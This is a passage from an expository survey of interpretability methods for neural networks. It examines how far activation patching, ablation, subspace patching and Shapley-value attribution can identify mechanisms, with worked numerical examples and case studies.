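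The units' contributions in this model are added together, and no unit responds to the loss of another. So, as Khemais notes, finding that a unit looks important under patching but dispensable under ablation is not by itself evidence of self-repair. The evidence for self-repair in the IOI circuit is stronger, because Wang and colleagues saw other heads change their contributions. Mean ablation reduces the disagreement between patching and ablation but does not remove it. If the reference set contains the two prompts equally often, each unit's mean is ¼, and replacing one unit with its mean brings the score to −¼, so the answer is still B.

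Khemais also found a gap of this kind in a small trained transformer. The network had to look up the value paired with a key, and a marker indicated whether the prompt contained the key itself or a substitute that the network first had to convert. Patching the output of the first MLP between the two formats moved the score by a median of 1.043 times the full difference and changed the answer in 85% of cases. When Khemais instead edited that MLP's weights to remove the directions in which the formats differed, the network still answered 57% of prompts correctly. The ablation caused enough errors to show that the MLP matters, as patching did, but the two methods give different estimates of how much. The result comes from a single network on an artificial task, and the theorem is exact only where the score is linear and the remaining units stay unchanged.

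### States that single-unit patching never reaches

Suppose that patching a head raises the logit difference by 0.5. Anyone who uses that number to explain a circuit assumes that the head would still add 0.5 if an earlier head changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why patching one unit at a time generally cannot test this assumption.

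Let A be a unit and B a later unit that reads A's output. If one number summarises each output, *a* for A and *b* for B, then every run of the model is a point in a plane. In the simplest case B's output depends on A's along a straight line, b = ma + c, and the clean run sits on that line at (a₀, b₀). There are two single-unit experiments:

- The experimenter patches A and lets B recompute, which moves the point along the line b = ma + c.
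- The experimenter patches B and leaves A alone, which moves the point along the vertical line a = a₀.

However many donor prompts the experimenter uses, the results cover only these two lines. Now consider the expression

g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The product g is zero everywhere on both lines, because its second factor is zero on the first line and its first factor is zero on the second. Adding any multiple of g to any account of how the model's output depends on *a* and *b* therefore leaves the account's predictions for every single-unit patch unchanged.

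For example, suppose B copies A, so b = a, and both are 1 in the clean run. Two rival accounts of the output are a + b and a + b + (a − 1)(b − a).

| Experiment | a | b | First account | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A to 0, B recomputes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A to 0, hold B at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under both accounts, B contributes 1 to the output when A is on. When A is off, B still contributes 1 under the first account but nothing under the rival. The accounts therefore differ on whether B's contribution depends on A, and only the test in the last row, which requires control of both units, can distinguish them.

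Kadu and colleagues also calculate how many such hidden terms there are. Suppose the researcher will consider any account that is a polynomial of degree 3 or less. For two units, such a polynomial has 10 coefficients (for 1, a, b, a², ab, b², a³, a²b, ab² and b³). Along a straight line it reduces to a cubic in one variable, which has 4. Two lines would then fix 8 quantities, but they cross at the clean run, so one of these is a duplicate and the experiments fix only 7. That leaves (10 − 7)/10 = 30.0% of the space of accounts undetermined. For k units, the k lines fix 1 + 3k quantities, and the undetermined share grows:

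| Units | Coefficients of a cubic | Fixed by single-unit patching | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

These are shares of a mathematical space, so 71.4% is not the probability that a researcher has the wrong account of five units. The gaps do not come from using too few prompts. Patching the units jointly, using every combination of at least four values per unit, determines all the coefficients.

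What single-unit patching can miss also depends on the shape of the connection from A to B. A polynomial that is zero along a curve must be at least as complicated as the curve, so patching cannot miss interactions simpler than the curve of the connection. If the connection is a straight line, patching can miss terms of degree 2, such as g. If it is the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream, Kadu and colleagues prove that patching can miss only terms of degree 5 or more. If it is the softmax function, which attention heads use to divide their attention between positions, patching cannot miss polynomial terms of any degree. These proofs all assume that one number describes each unit and that B responds to A exactly according to the formula.

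### Weak evidence in trained models

When an experimenter patches A in a trained model, the values of *a* and *b* do not fall exactly on a line, because two donor prompts that give the same *a* can give slightly different values of *b*. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with a pair of attention layers as A and B. In every run, there was enough scatter for single-unit patching to distinguish every pair of cubic accounts in principle, but in practice the evidence was often weak. They fitted a line to the recorded states, constructed g from it, and found that the average squared size of g was more than ten times larger under joint patching than under single-unit patching in 171 of the 185 runs.

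If g is small at every state the experiment reaches, two accounts that differ by a multiple of g make nearly the same predictions, and ordinary noise can hide the difference. An arbitrary difference between accounts can also be larger under joint patching by chance, so Kadu and colleagues generated 200 random differences for each run. In 180 runs, the ratio for g was higher than the ratios for 95% of the random differences.

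These results concern what patching could detect and do not show that the models contain such interactions. Kadu and colleagues make no claim about how common the problem is in general, because they chose the analysis after inspecting the data and the 185 runs share prompts and tasks. Reducing each layer to a single number could also have discarded an interaction.

The comparison also depends on the range of patched values. The single-unit patches went beyond the clean or donor value by up to half the distance between the two. When the joint patches used only the donors' actual values, joint patching seemed to detect some difference less well than single-unit patching in 105 runs. When both kinds of patching covered the same range, the number fell to 9.

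### The four-point test

The direct way to find out whether B's effect depends on A is to run the missing combinations. Let Y(u, v) be the output when the experimenter forces A to the value u and B to the value v. Kadu and colleagues compute

T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, b₀)] − [Y(a₀, v) − Y(a₀, b₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of patching B after A has changed, and the second is the effect of the same patch in the otherwise clean model. If T is 0, B's measured effect is the same in both cases. In the example above, with u and v both 0, T is 0 on the first account and 1 on the rival. Apart from the sign, T is the interaction between the two units, and the experimenter controls B in every run used to measure it.

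Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with four S-inhibition heads as A and three name-movers as B. On three prompts, 31 of the 36 combinations of head pair and prompt passed a check that the output varied enough to analyse. For each, they measured T at 256 pairs of forced values. In the median combination, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name-mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size (a root-mean-square average over the 256 pairs). The largest single value in each combination had a median of 17.4%.

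Kadu and colleagues then registered two criteria in advance and repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. T had to average less than 0.10 logits and less than 1% of the full range of the name-mover's effect. All eight templates met both criteria, but the criteria were lenient. Kadu and colleagues had chosen them after seeing the first results, in which the median T was 0.007 logits. The full range was also about 6.5 times the typical effect, so 1% of the range is roughly 6.5% of the typical effect.

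A third registered comparison was inconclusive. Kadu and colleagues used early heads with no known role in the task as controls in place of the S-inhibition heads, but most of the controls' T values were too close to the computer's rounding error to measure reliably. Because their plan required every criterion to pass, they classify the whole result as exploratory.

S-inhibition heads change where the name-movers attend and so what they write. The four-point test removes this influence by forcing the name-mover's output, so the small T means only that later layers combine these two heads' outputs almost additively. The result is therefore compatible with the strong dependence between heads that Aghilar and colleagues measured in the same circuit, where the later heads were free to respond.

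Kadu and colleagues also checked whether they could have predicted T without the extra runs. They fitted a cubic model to the single-unit data and used it to predict T for held-out values of the forced outputs. Its median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero. The single-unit data were consistent with large interactions that the network does not have, and only the extra runs, two for each pair of values, ruled them out.

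### The subspace patching illusion

Patching both units helps when the experimenter knows which units to patch. Many researchers suspect that networks represent features as *directions* in a layer's activations, meaning particular weighted combinations of neurons, and they patch only the part of the activation that lies along such a direction. With h for the activation in the current run, h′ for the activation in the donor run and v for a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

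h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace can change the answer as intended through a direction the model does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network with three neurons that copies its input x to its output. The neurons' activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is their sum with weights 0, 2 and 1. Only the third neuron carries x to the output. The first also equals x but does not affect the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0.

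If the current input is 1 and the donor input is 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two neurons gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch changes the output because the first neuron's activation differs between the inputs and the second neuron connects to the output. But neither neuron carries the input to the output in the unpatched network, and no input produces the state (3, 2, 1).

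Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. On the IOI task, S-inhibition heads send information to the name-movers, including whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers looked for the direction that carries this order information at layer 8, between the two groups of heads. They used *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it has the desired effect. They ran one search in the residual stream and another in the neurons of the layer-8 MLP, which had seemed to play almost no part in the circuit.

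| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average. Patching one direction in the MLP had a far larger effect than patching the entire MLP, which slightly helped the correct answer. The MLP's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on anything later in the model. When Makelov and colleagues removed the component along these directions from the direction they had found, most of its effect disappeared. A comparable test on the residual-stream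 direction reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

The result could also mean that the MLP contains two signals about the names' positions that normally cancel, and that the patch changed only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because their argument predicts a direction of this kind in nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a model. Either way, the successful patch does not show whether the MLP transmits the position information in ordinary use. Patching the whole MLP as well is an easy check, because if patching one direction has a much larger effect, the difference needs explaining.

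### The reply from the method's developers

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend distributed alignment search, which several of them developed. They agree that directions like the one in the MLP are probably common, but reject the word "illusion" and regard the finding as a fact about the geometry of the network's representations.

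They argue that the test for illusions would also reject the correct answer. In the three-neuron network, they split the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a part that has no effect on the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the undisputed direction seems to lose 80% of its effect.

This calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length, although the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. With the remainder rescaled, the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so nothing is lost, whereas Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger. But the illusory direction's remainder points the same way, so it passes too, and the test cannot separate the two directions in this network. This supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the example, though not for the reason they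 give. Makelov and colleagues had already called the distinction artificial in this case, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions. A real MLP writes to hundreds of dimensions, so different directions can leave different remainders, which makes the test informative.

Wu and colleagues also object to the metric. The MLP direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a model that is almost undecided can lose half of its logit difference without noticeably changing its behaviour. GPT-2 small, however, strongly favours the correct name on this task. Its average logit difference of 3.5 corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, and a fall of 46.7% would reduce those odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that a graded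 measure is better suited to circuits in which several parts contribute to one signal, since three parts that each reduced the logit difference by half of its original value would together reverse the answer.

The choice of metric also affects one of Wu and colleagues' findings about single units. They searched each attention head in layer 8 separately for the message about name position, and no single head flipped any answers. The two most important heads together flipped fewer than 20%, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the information is spread across all the heads. Heads that each shift the logit difference part of the way would produce the same result, because a count of flipped answers leaves out partial shifts until they add up to enough to flip an answer.

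Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues say, a direction fitted that way may work for no other fact. It would then reveal little about how the model stores facts. This criticism does not affect the IOI result, which Wu and colleagues reproduced. Intervening in the residual stream flipped 70% of answers, while intervening in the MLP flipped 4%.

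The remaining dispute is mainly about what a successful patch is evidence for. It shows that the output would change if the activation moved along the direction, but not that the activation moves that way on real prompts or that the model solves the task by moving it.

### Proposals to state assumptions

In 2026 several researchers proposed that papers should say what their interventions can identify. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make the most formal demand. A paper that makes a causal claim should say so in its abstract and name the strategy that supports the claim. The main text should list the assumptions behind it, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For activation patching, they list three:

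- *Circuit completeness*: the chosen units include every causal route to the behaviour.
- *Pathway exclusivity*: the patch does not activate a route that is normally dormant.
- *Metric sufficiency*: the metric captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

Backup heads outside the circuit violate the first assumption, and the subspace illusion violates the second. Lin and Liu summarise their complaint as "validation is not identification", meaning that a large patching effect shows that something changed, but not that the proposed mechanism caused the change.

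Lin and Liu support the proposal with two surveys. In the first, one reader examined ten chosen papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. In the second, two readers classified 30 papers and also found none, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found such a section in the body of a paper. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about how often researchers state assumptions, although Lin and Liu say their case rests on the logic of causal claims and not on these counts.

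Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to match each claim to a rung of Pearl's *causal ladder*. The first rung covers associations, such as the finding that certain activations predict whether a model will refuse a request. The second covers the effects of interventions, such as a change in the refusal rate when an experimenter alters those activations. The third covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as the claim that the model would have refused a particular request if the activations had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. By this standard, a patching experiment can show that changing some units is sufficient to change a behaviour on average. Calling those units *the* mechanism also implies that they are necessary and that no other units would have the same effect.

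In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method allowed. They inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which they acknowledge may be conventions of the field rather than deliberate causal claims.

Counterfactuals, the third rung, are easier to test in neural networks than in most systems. A doctor cannot observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without a drug, so counterfactuals in medicine require assumptions. An experimenter can run a network on the same prompt twice, with and without a certain head. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that the network contains no randomness of its own, so a given prompt and intervention always produce the same result. The experimenter must still choose a replacement value, decide which other units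 may respond, and translate the result into human concepts. Joshi and colleagues are most concerned with the translation.

Asiaee proposes that papers declare the distributions of prompts and interventions over which they average, then report an interval for the average. Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop when they look good. Asiaee uses *confidence sequences*, which are valid at all sample sizes simultaneously, so researchers can check repeatedly and stop when they choose.

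An experiment's conclusion can depend on the distribution of interventions it uses. Asiaee compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. The test swapped the values of some of those neurons between two images in both versions and checked whether the versions still agreed. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Readers could not interpret either figure without knowing the swapping rate.

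The same method can estimate a circuit's recovery precisely without showing which circuit is the better account of the model. Asiaee tested five IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads by restoring their clean activity in corrupted runs, and all five recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the behaviour. Certifying a recovery of at least 90% took 110 runs for the 3-head circuit and 102 for the 13-head circuit. The certificates are sound, but denoising late heads also restores what earlier heads fed them, so a high score is compatible with many different accounts of the earlier heads. Asiaee says that the method addresses estimation, not identification.

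### What could be said against these demands

One objection is that interpretability is a kind of engineering, so a method deserves trust if it works. Lin and Liu answer that engineers who make no causal claims can describe their results without causal words and ignore the rules. Joshi and colleagues consider a more developed version, that researchers should choose practical test tasks and judge methods by their success on them. They reply that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal, and they cite probes that failed when the data changed. But researchers discovered those failures by testing on changed data, which required no theory of identification. The theory is most useful when such a test is impossible or too dangerous, as it may be for rare behaviours with serious consequences.

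Lists of assumptions can also be incomplete. No one would have thought to declare that a patch activates no dormant pathway before dormant pathways had been conceived of, and Makelov and colleagues exposed the problem by experiment. Declaring an assumption, such as circuit completeness, also doesn't make it plausible. Kadu and colleagues' recommendations are easier to act on because they specify what to measure. They recommend that researchers record the internal states their patches produce as well as the outputs, and run the four-point test before reusing a head's measured effect in a changed model.

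Lin and Liu also foresee that authors might paste in standard paragraphs to satisfy the rules, and they want reviewers to tell real disclosure from boilerplate. Their own survey suggests this would be hard, since its two readers, working from the same written instructions, agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper had disclosed its assumptions.

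## Averaging a unit's contribution over many combinations

Ablating units in combination reveals interactions, but it produces too many numbers to interpret easily. Aghilar and colleagues obtained 1,024 measurements for a single behaviour from just ten IOI heads. Researchers often reduce such data to one score per unit by averaging the unit's effect over many combinations of the other units. Unlike the effect of ablating the unit alone, this average also reflects what the unit does when others are missing.

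### The Shapley value

The usual average comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered players who earn a sum together, where the amount each one adds depends on who else takes part. He had the players join one at a time, credited each with the rise in earnings when they joined, and averaged each player's credits over every possible order.

In a network, the players are units. Let v(S) be the measured output when the experimenter leaves the units in a set S intact and ablates all the others. For n units, the Shapley value of unit i is

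φ(i) = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all n! orders

where S is the set of units that come before i in the order. The bracket is i's *marginal contribution* to S. Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions, which *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) restates:

- *Efficiency*: the values of all units add up to the output of the intact network minus its output with every unit ablated.
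- *Symmetry*: two units that make the same difference to every set have the same value.
- *Null unit*: a unit that never makes a difference has a value of 0.
- *Additivity*: if the metric is the sum of two others, such as the scores on two prompts, each unit's value is the sum of its values for those two.

When Shapley values and interaction terms both measure losses from removal, a unit's Shapley value equals its single-unit effect, plus half of every pairwise interaction that includes it, a third of every three-way interaction that includes it, and so on. Each interaction is therefore split equally among the units in it.

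Even 19 units can be ordered in about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ways, so researchers sample orders at random. For each sampled order, they start with the intact network, ablate the units one by one, and record how much the output changes at each step. With n units, each order takes about n runs and gives one marginal contribution per unit. A unit's average over the sampled orders is an unbiased estimate of its average over all orders, but halving the error takes four times as many runs.

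### From worms to image classifiers

Neuroscientists began analysing multiple lesions before they adopted this average. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003) gave each neuron in a small evolved network a contribution value, choosing the values that together best predicted performance after multiple lesions. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) used the Shapley value instead and called the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. The first versions needed the network's performance, or an approximation to it, under every combination of lesions. The same group addressed this requirement in *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006).

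Biological experiments rarely cover every combination. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, reanalysed laser ablations of eight pairs of neurons that the worm *C. elegans* uses to sense chemicals. The data covered 31 of the 256 combinations, and a statistical model predicted the other 225. In tests on held-out measurements, the model explained 65% to 80% of the variation. The ASE pair contributed most to finding all four attractants studied. The ASH pair had a negative value, meaning that, on average, the worm would find the attractants more easily without it. This agrees with separate evidence that ASH helps the worm avoid toxic chemicals.

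Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the method to large image classifiers in *Neuron Shapley*. They scored all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 (a filter detects one pattern across the whole image), using mean ablation to remove filters and overall accuracy to measure performance. To save time, they stopped sampling a filter once it was clear whether it ranked among the 100 most important. On a smaller network, this reduced the number of samples needed for most filters from about 100,000 to fewer than 10,000. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same sampling strategy for networks that must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

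Ablating the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Ablating 20 random filters did not change it. Random filters are an easy baseline to beat, but Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters for four single classes, such as zebras. For those classes, removing the filters ranked highest by Shapley value did more damage than removing those ranked highest by single-filter ablation. The method is therefore useful for choosing which units to remove together. It is harder to judge, in a network of that size, whether it also helps explain what the units do.

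### A network that plays Space Invaders

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) wanted to compare single lesions with multiple ones in a network small enough for them to trace its workings, partly in response to Jonas and Kording's microprocessor experiment. An evolutionary algorithm designed the network by adding and removing neurons and connections and adjusting the weights. The final network had 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve input neurons, which have negative labels, received a compressed version of the last two frames of the game, and six output neurons represented the available actions.

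The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player. It scored 175 when the researchers replaced its input with noise and 129 when they shuffled its weights, so it had learned a little about the game.

Fakhar and Hilgetag first lesioned every neuron and every connection separately, running 512 trials of 16 games for each lesion. To lesion a neuron, they cut all its connections. They then estimated Shapley values for the neurons and for the connections from 1,000 random orders each, which gave around 70,000 combinations of lesions.

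| Lesioned part | Effect when lesioned alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 0, with all 11 of its connections | Almost none | Highest of all neurons |
| Neuron 0's connection to itself | Largest loss | Highest of all connections |
| Connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0 | Almost none | Large and negative |

Cutting one connection of neuron 0 did more damage than any other single lesion, yet cutting that connection along with the neuron's other ten did almost no harm. The lesions that hurt performance most also tended to disrupt the correlations between neurons' activity most. This is only weak support for the single-lesion ranking, because both measurements come from lesioning one part at a time, and the Shapley values showed no such relation.

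### How the loop works

Neuron 0 stands for "no action" and is excited by input neuron −4. Neuron 0 also inhibits itself more strongly as it becomes more active. Neuron 4 stands for one of the actions the network chooses most often, and depends heavily on input neuron −1. The activities of −1 and −4 are negatively correlated, so neuron 4 tends to receive less drive when neuron 0 receives more.

In the intact network, the loop keeps neuron 0 from winning this competition. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut the loop, neuron 0 became overactive, and the network chose "no action" so often that its score collapsed. When they also cut the connection from −4, nothing drove neuron 0 and the score recovered. Lesioning the whole neuron did no harm because it cuts both connections.

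This is the Sprague effect in a network whose weights never change. It follows the rule "*a* OR NOT *b*" from the discussion of interactions, with the loop as *a* and the input from −4 as *b*, because the network plays normally if the loop is present or the input is absent. The Shapley value of *a* is ½, because it adds 0 if it joins first, when the output is already 1, and raises the output from 0 to 1 if it joins after *b*. The Shapley value of *b* is −½, because it lowers the output by 1 if it joins first and changes nothing if it joins after *a*.

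The signs match those that Fakhar and Hilgetag measured. The average has an advantage here because lesioning the input from −4 alone does not show that the connection can do harm. The values also distinguish this rule from AND, which gives both units a value of +½, even though the pairwise interaction is the same under both rules.

The mechanism does not fully explain the ranking. Lesioning neuron 0 alone does almost no harm, so it must rank first among the neurons because of combinations in which other neurons are lesioned too. The loop cannot easily account for this, because lesioning neuron 0 also removes the input that the loop restrains. Fakhar and Hilgetag trace the two connections but not what happens in those combinations.

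They conclude that single lesions give "biased" results, which is true if the aim is to estimate the average. But the single lesion of neuron 0 correctly showed that this network can play without it, which someone trying to simplify the network would need to know. The results differ because a single lesion removes only one part of the network, while the other method averages over networks with many parts missing.

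### Larger networks and richer outputs

A single Shapley value doesn't show when a neuron contributes. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, compare this to an orchestra's cellist who plays one outstanding solo but may still have a modest average value, because the other cellists cover the rest of the part. They therefore calculated a separate Shapley value at each moment of a network's output. In a network trained to continue a chaotic signal, one neuron's activity barely fluctuated but its contribution to the output was large, so recording its activity would have given a poor idea of its influence.

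Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units*, extended this from moments in time to every element of an output, such as each pixel of an image or each logit of a language model. They ablated combinations of units as before but recorded the whole output each time, so each unit gets a map of its contributions, which they call a Shapley mode, with the same shape as the output.

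The largest model Dixit and colleagues studied was Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts language model. Each of its 32 layers has eight alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to two of them. They treated the 256 experts as units and sampled 1,000 orders, which took nearly nine days on one graphics processor. They found that some experts contributed mainly to particular languages, and that in small MLPs, regularisation (a training penalty that discourages large weights) concentrated the contributions in a few units. They also applied the method to an image generator and reported an inverted hierarchy in how its layers produce pixels.

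The maps show which outputs a unit affects, not just how much it matters overall. Calling an expert language-specific is still open to the same objection as calling a transistor specific to Donkey Kong, because French text, for example, may need some general operation more often than text in other languages does.

The number of runs required also limits how small the units can be. Sampling 1,000 orders of Qwen3-4B's 350,208 MLP neurons would take about 350 million runs, compared with 256,000 for Mixtral's experts.

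### One half under AND and under OR

Dixit and colleagues say that their method shows what a unit does but not how. The two-unit example suggests that even the claim about what a unit does is too strong.

| Rule | *a* joins first | *a* joins second | Shapley value of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* AND *b* | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| *a* OR *b* | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| (*a* + *b*) / 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value of *a* is ½ in all three cases, and so is that of *b*. With two units, adding *a* first is the same as denoising it in the corrupted run, and adding it second is the reverse of noising it in the clean run. The difference between these two effects distinguishes AND from OR, but the Shapley value averages the effects and so can't distinguish the two cases.

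*Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) makes the same point in terms of information. With two elements, the value of each is its unique contribution plus half of the information they share and half of the information they provide only together. A large value could therefore come from any of the three.

Sampling more combinations can't recover the missing information, because even exact Shapley values don't contain it. Measured relative to the fully ablated network, the outputs for all combinations of n units are 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, but there are only n Shapley values. For ten heads, the calculation reduces 1,023 numbers to 10. Networks whose outputs differ only in the other 1,013 dimensions have identical Shapley values.

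*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises a related objection about scores for a model's inputs. The Shapley value fits intuition when a model adds its inputs, because an input with a larger coefficient receives a larger value. When the model multiplies its inputs, the value an input receives can be unrelated to that input. Suppose the output is the product of three inputs that average zero, and the experimenter replaces any missing input with its average. The output is then 0 unless all three inputs are present. For inputs of 2, 3 and 10, the output is 60 and each input receives a value of 20. The same arithmetic applies to units inside a network.

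### Networks with half their units missing

In a random order, a unit is equally likely to join at any position. When one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads joins, at least 72 of the other 143 are still missing in half of all orders, and at most ten are missing in about 8%. An ordinary ablation of the intact model, in which no other head is missing, corresponds to one of the 144 positions. The average therefore mostly describes heavily damaged networks, in which the surviving units may receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

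Ghorbani and Zou found that networks with few filters left perform at or near zero. To save time, they therefore stopped each removal sequence once accuracy fell below a threshold and counted all further removals as zero. As a result, only the less damaged networks affect the scores. How many of these networks there are depends on how quickly the network fails as filters are removed, and it may fail gradually.

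*SHAPE* (2026), a method for removing experts from mixture-of-experts models, avoids artificial damage by scoring experts only from combinations that the router selects on real prompts. It does not claim to calculate exact Shapley values. The drawback is that the scoring involves no intervention. It treats an expert as replaceable if the experts it works with are often active together without it, but the router may have left it out because it was not useful for those tokens.

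Another option is to change the weights in the average, which *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) mentions as a generalisation of its own method. In a weighted Banzhaf value, for example, the experimenter chooses the probability that each other unit is intact. At 95%, about seven of the other 143 heads would be missing in a typical combination. The values would no longer add up to the total output, and the experimenter would have to defend the choice of 95%. Shapley's theorem appears to remove that choice by requiring the scores to divide up the total fairly, but none of its four conditions concerns how likely a combination is or whether the network ever enters it.

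### Pointing to units and adding interactions back

Defenders can reply that the value was never meant to identify an operation. Fakhar and Hilgetag write that it "by default does not reveal mechanisms" and recommend it as a first step, for deciding which elements to study. In their own experiment, they used the values to single out two of the 51 connections, then recorded activity in the network to find out what those connections did.

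A score that ignores interactions between heads may find important heads as well as one that models them, with fewer evaluations. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for heads that Llama 3.1 8B needs for mathematics by ablating varied sets of heads and fitting a model with no interaction terms. It needed 300 evaluations to search all 1,024 heads. Ablating its top five heads reduced accuracy about as much as ablating the top five from a method that models interactions, which used 500 evaluations to search only 96 heads. The paper concludes that modelling interactions was unnecessary for finding the heads. However, the comparison ran the interaction method with a tenth of its usual number of evaluations, and finding important heads doesn't require predicting what happens to the others.

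The other reply is to report interactions as well. Kaufman and colleagues define the interaction of two units as the value of the pair, treated as one unit, minus the value of each when the other is missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag applied this to all pairs of connections, and the loop and the input from −4 had by far the strongest positive interaction, or "net-synergy". That term could mislead here, because under the corresponding rule the two connections together contribute nothing, since the output is 1 with both and 1 with neither. The interaction is positive only because the input does harm without the loop. To make the calculation feasible, Fakhar and Hilgetag also cut the sample to 100 orders and kept only pairs more than two standard deviations from the mean, a cutoff that they acknowledge affects how many Sprague effects they found.

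Interactions can nevertheless show what the values leave out, as another of Kaufman and colleagues' cases illustrates. They measured how well yeast survived ultraviolet light after researchers had knocked out different combinations of five genes involved in DNA repair. From 21 of the 32 combinations and predictions for the rest, they derived a formula in which each gene is 1 if intact and 0 if knocked out:

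survival = RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1)

Dividing each term equally among its genes gives Shapley values of about 0.43 for RAD18, 0.25 for REV3, 0.19 for RAD24 and 0.14 for ELG1. The formula shows that this kind of repair stops without RAD18, but the Shapley value of 0.43 does not, because a gene that added 0.43 regardless of the others would have the same value.

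*ProxySPEX* (2025) used a similar model to estimate interactions among attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, based on sampled ablations on multiple-choice questions about American history. Interactions, particularly between heads in the same layer, accounted for a much larger share of the effects in deeper layers. A list with one score per head would therefore leave out more about later layers than earlier ones.

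Pairwise scores do not always capture how units work together. Aghilar and colleagues analyse a model whose output is 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1. Replacing any one input with a random value makes the output random, so the inputs are useful only as a set of three. Some pairwise scoring methods give every pair a score of 0. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs and give each a score of magnitude ¼, although no pair can predict the output. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) describes a sequence of explanations that adds pairs, then triples, and so on until it includes every interaction. The full explanation loses no information, but it has as many terms as the measurements that the average was supposed to condense.

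A study can also report how much a unit's contribution varies, which takes less computation. Aghilar and colleagues give the lowest and highest marginal contribution of each head over all 512 combinations of the other nine. The effect of the name-mover head 9.6 changes sign, which an average does not show. Restoring the head raised the logit difference by 0.19 in the most favourable combination and lowered it by 1.21 in the least favourable.

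## Aggregativity and near-decomposability in systems science

Shapley values and interaction terms summarise completed ablations. A researcher starting on a new network also needs to know whether studying its parts separately could explain the whole. Systems scientists and philosophers of biology worked on this question long before researchers began ablating attention heads. They developed the ideas of *near-decomposability*, which concerns how strongly groups of parts interact with one another, and *aggregativity*, which concerns whether a property of the whole is merely a sum of contributions from its parts.

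### Near-decomposability

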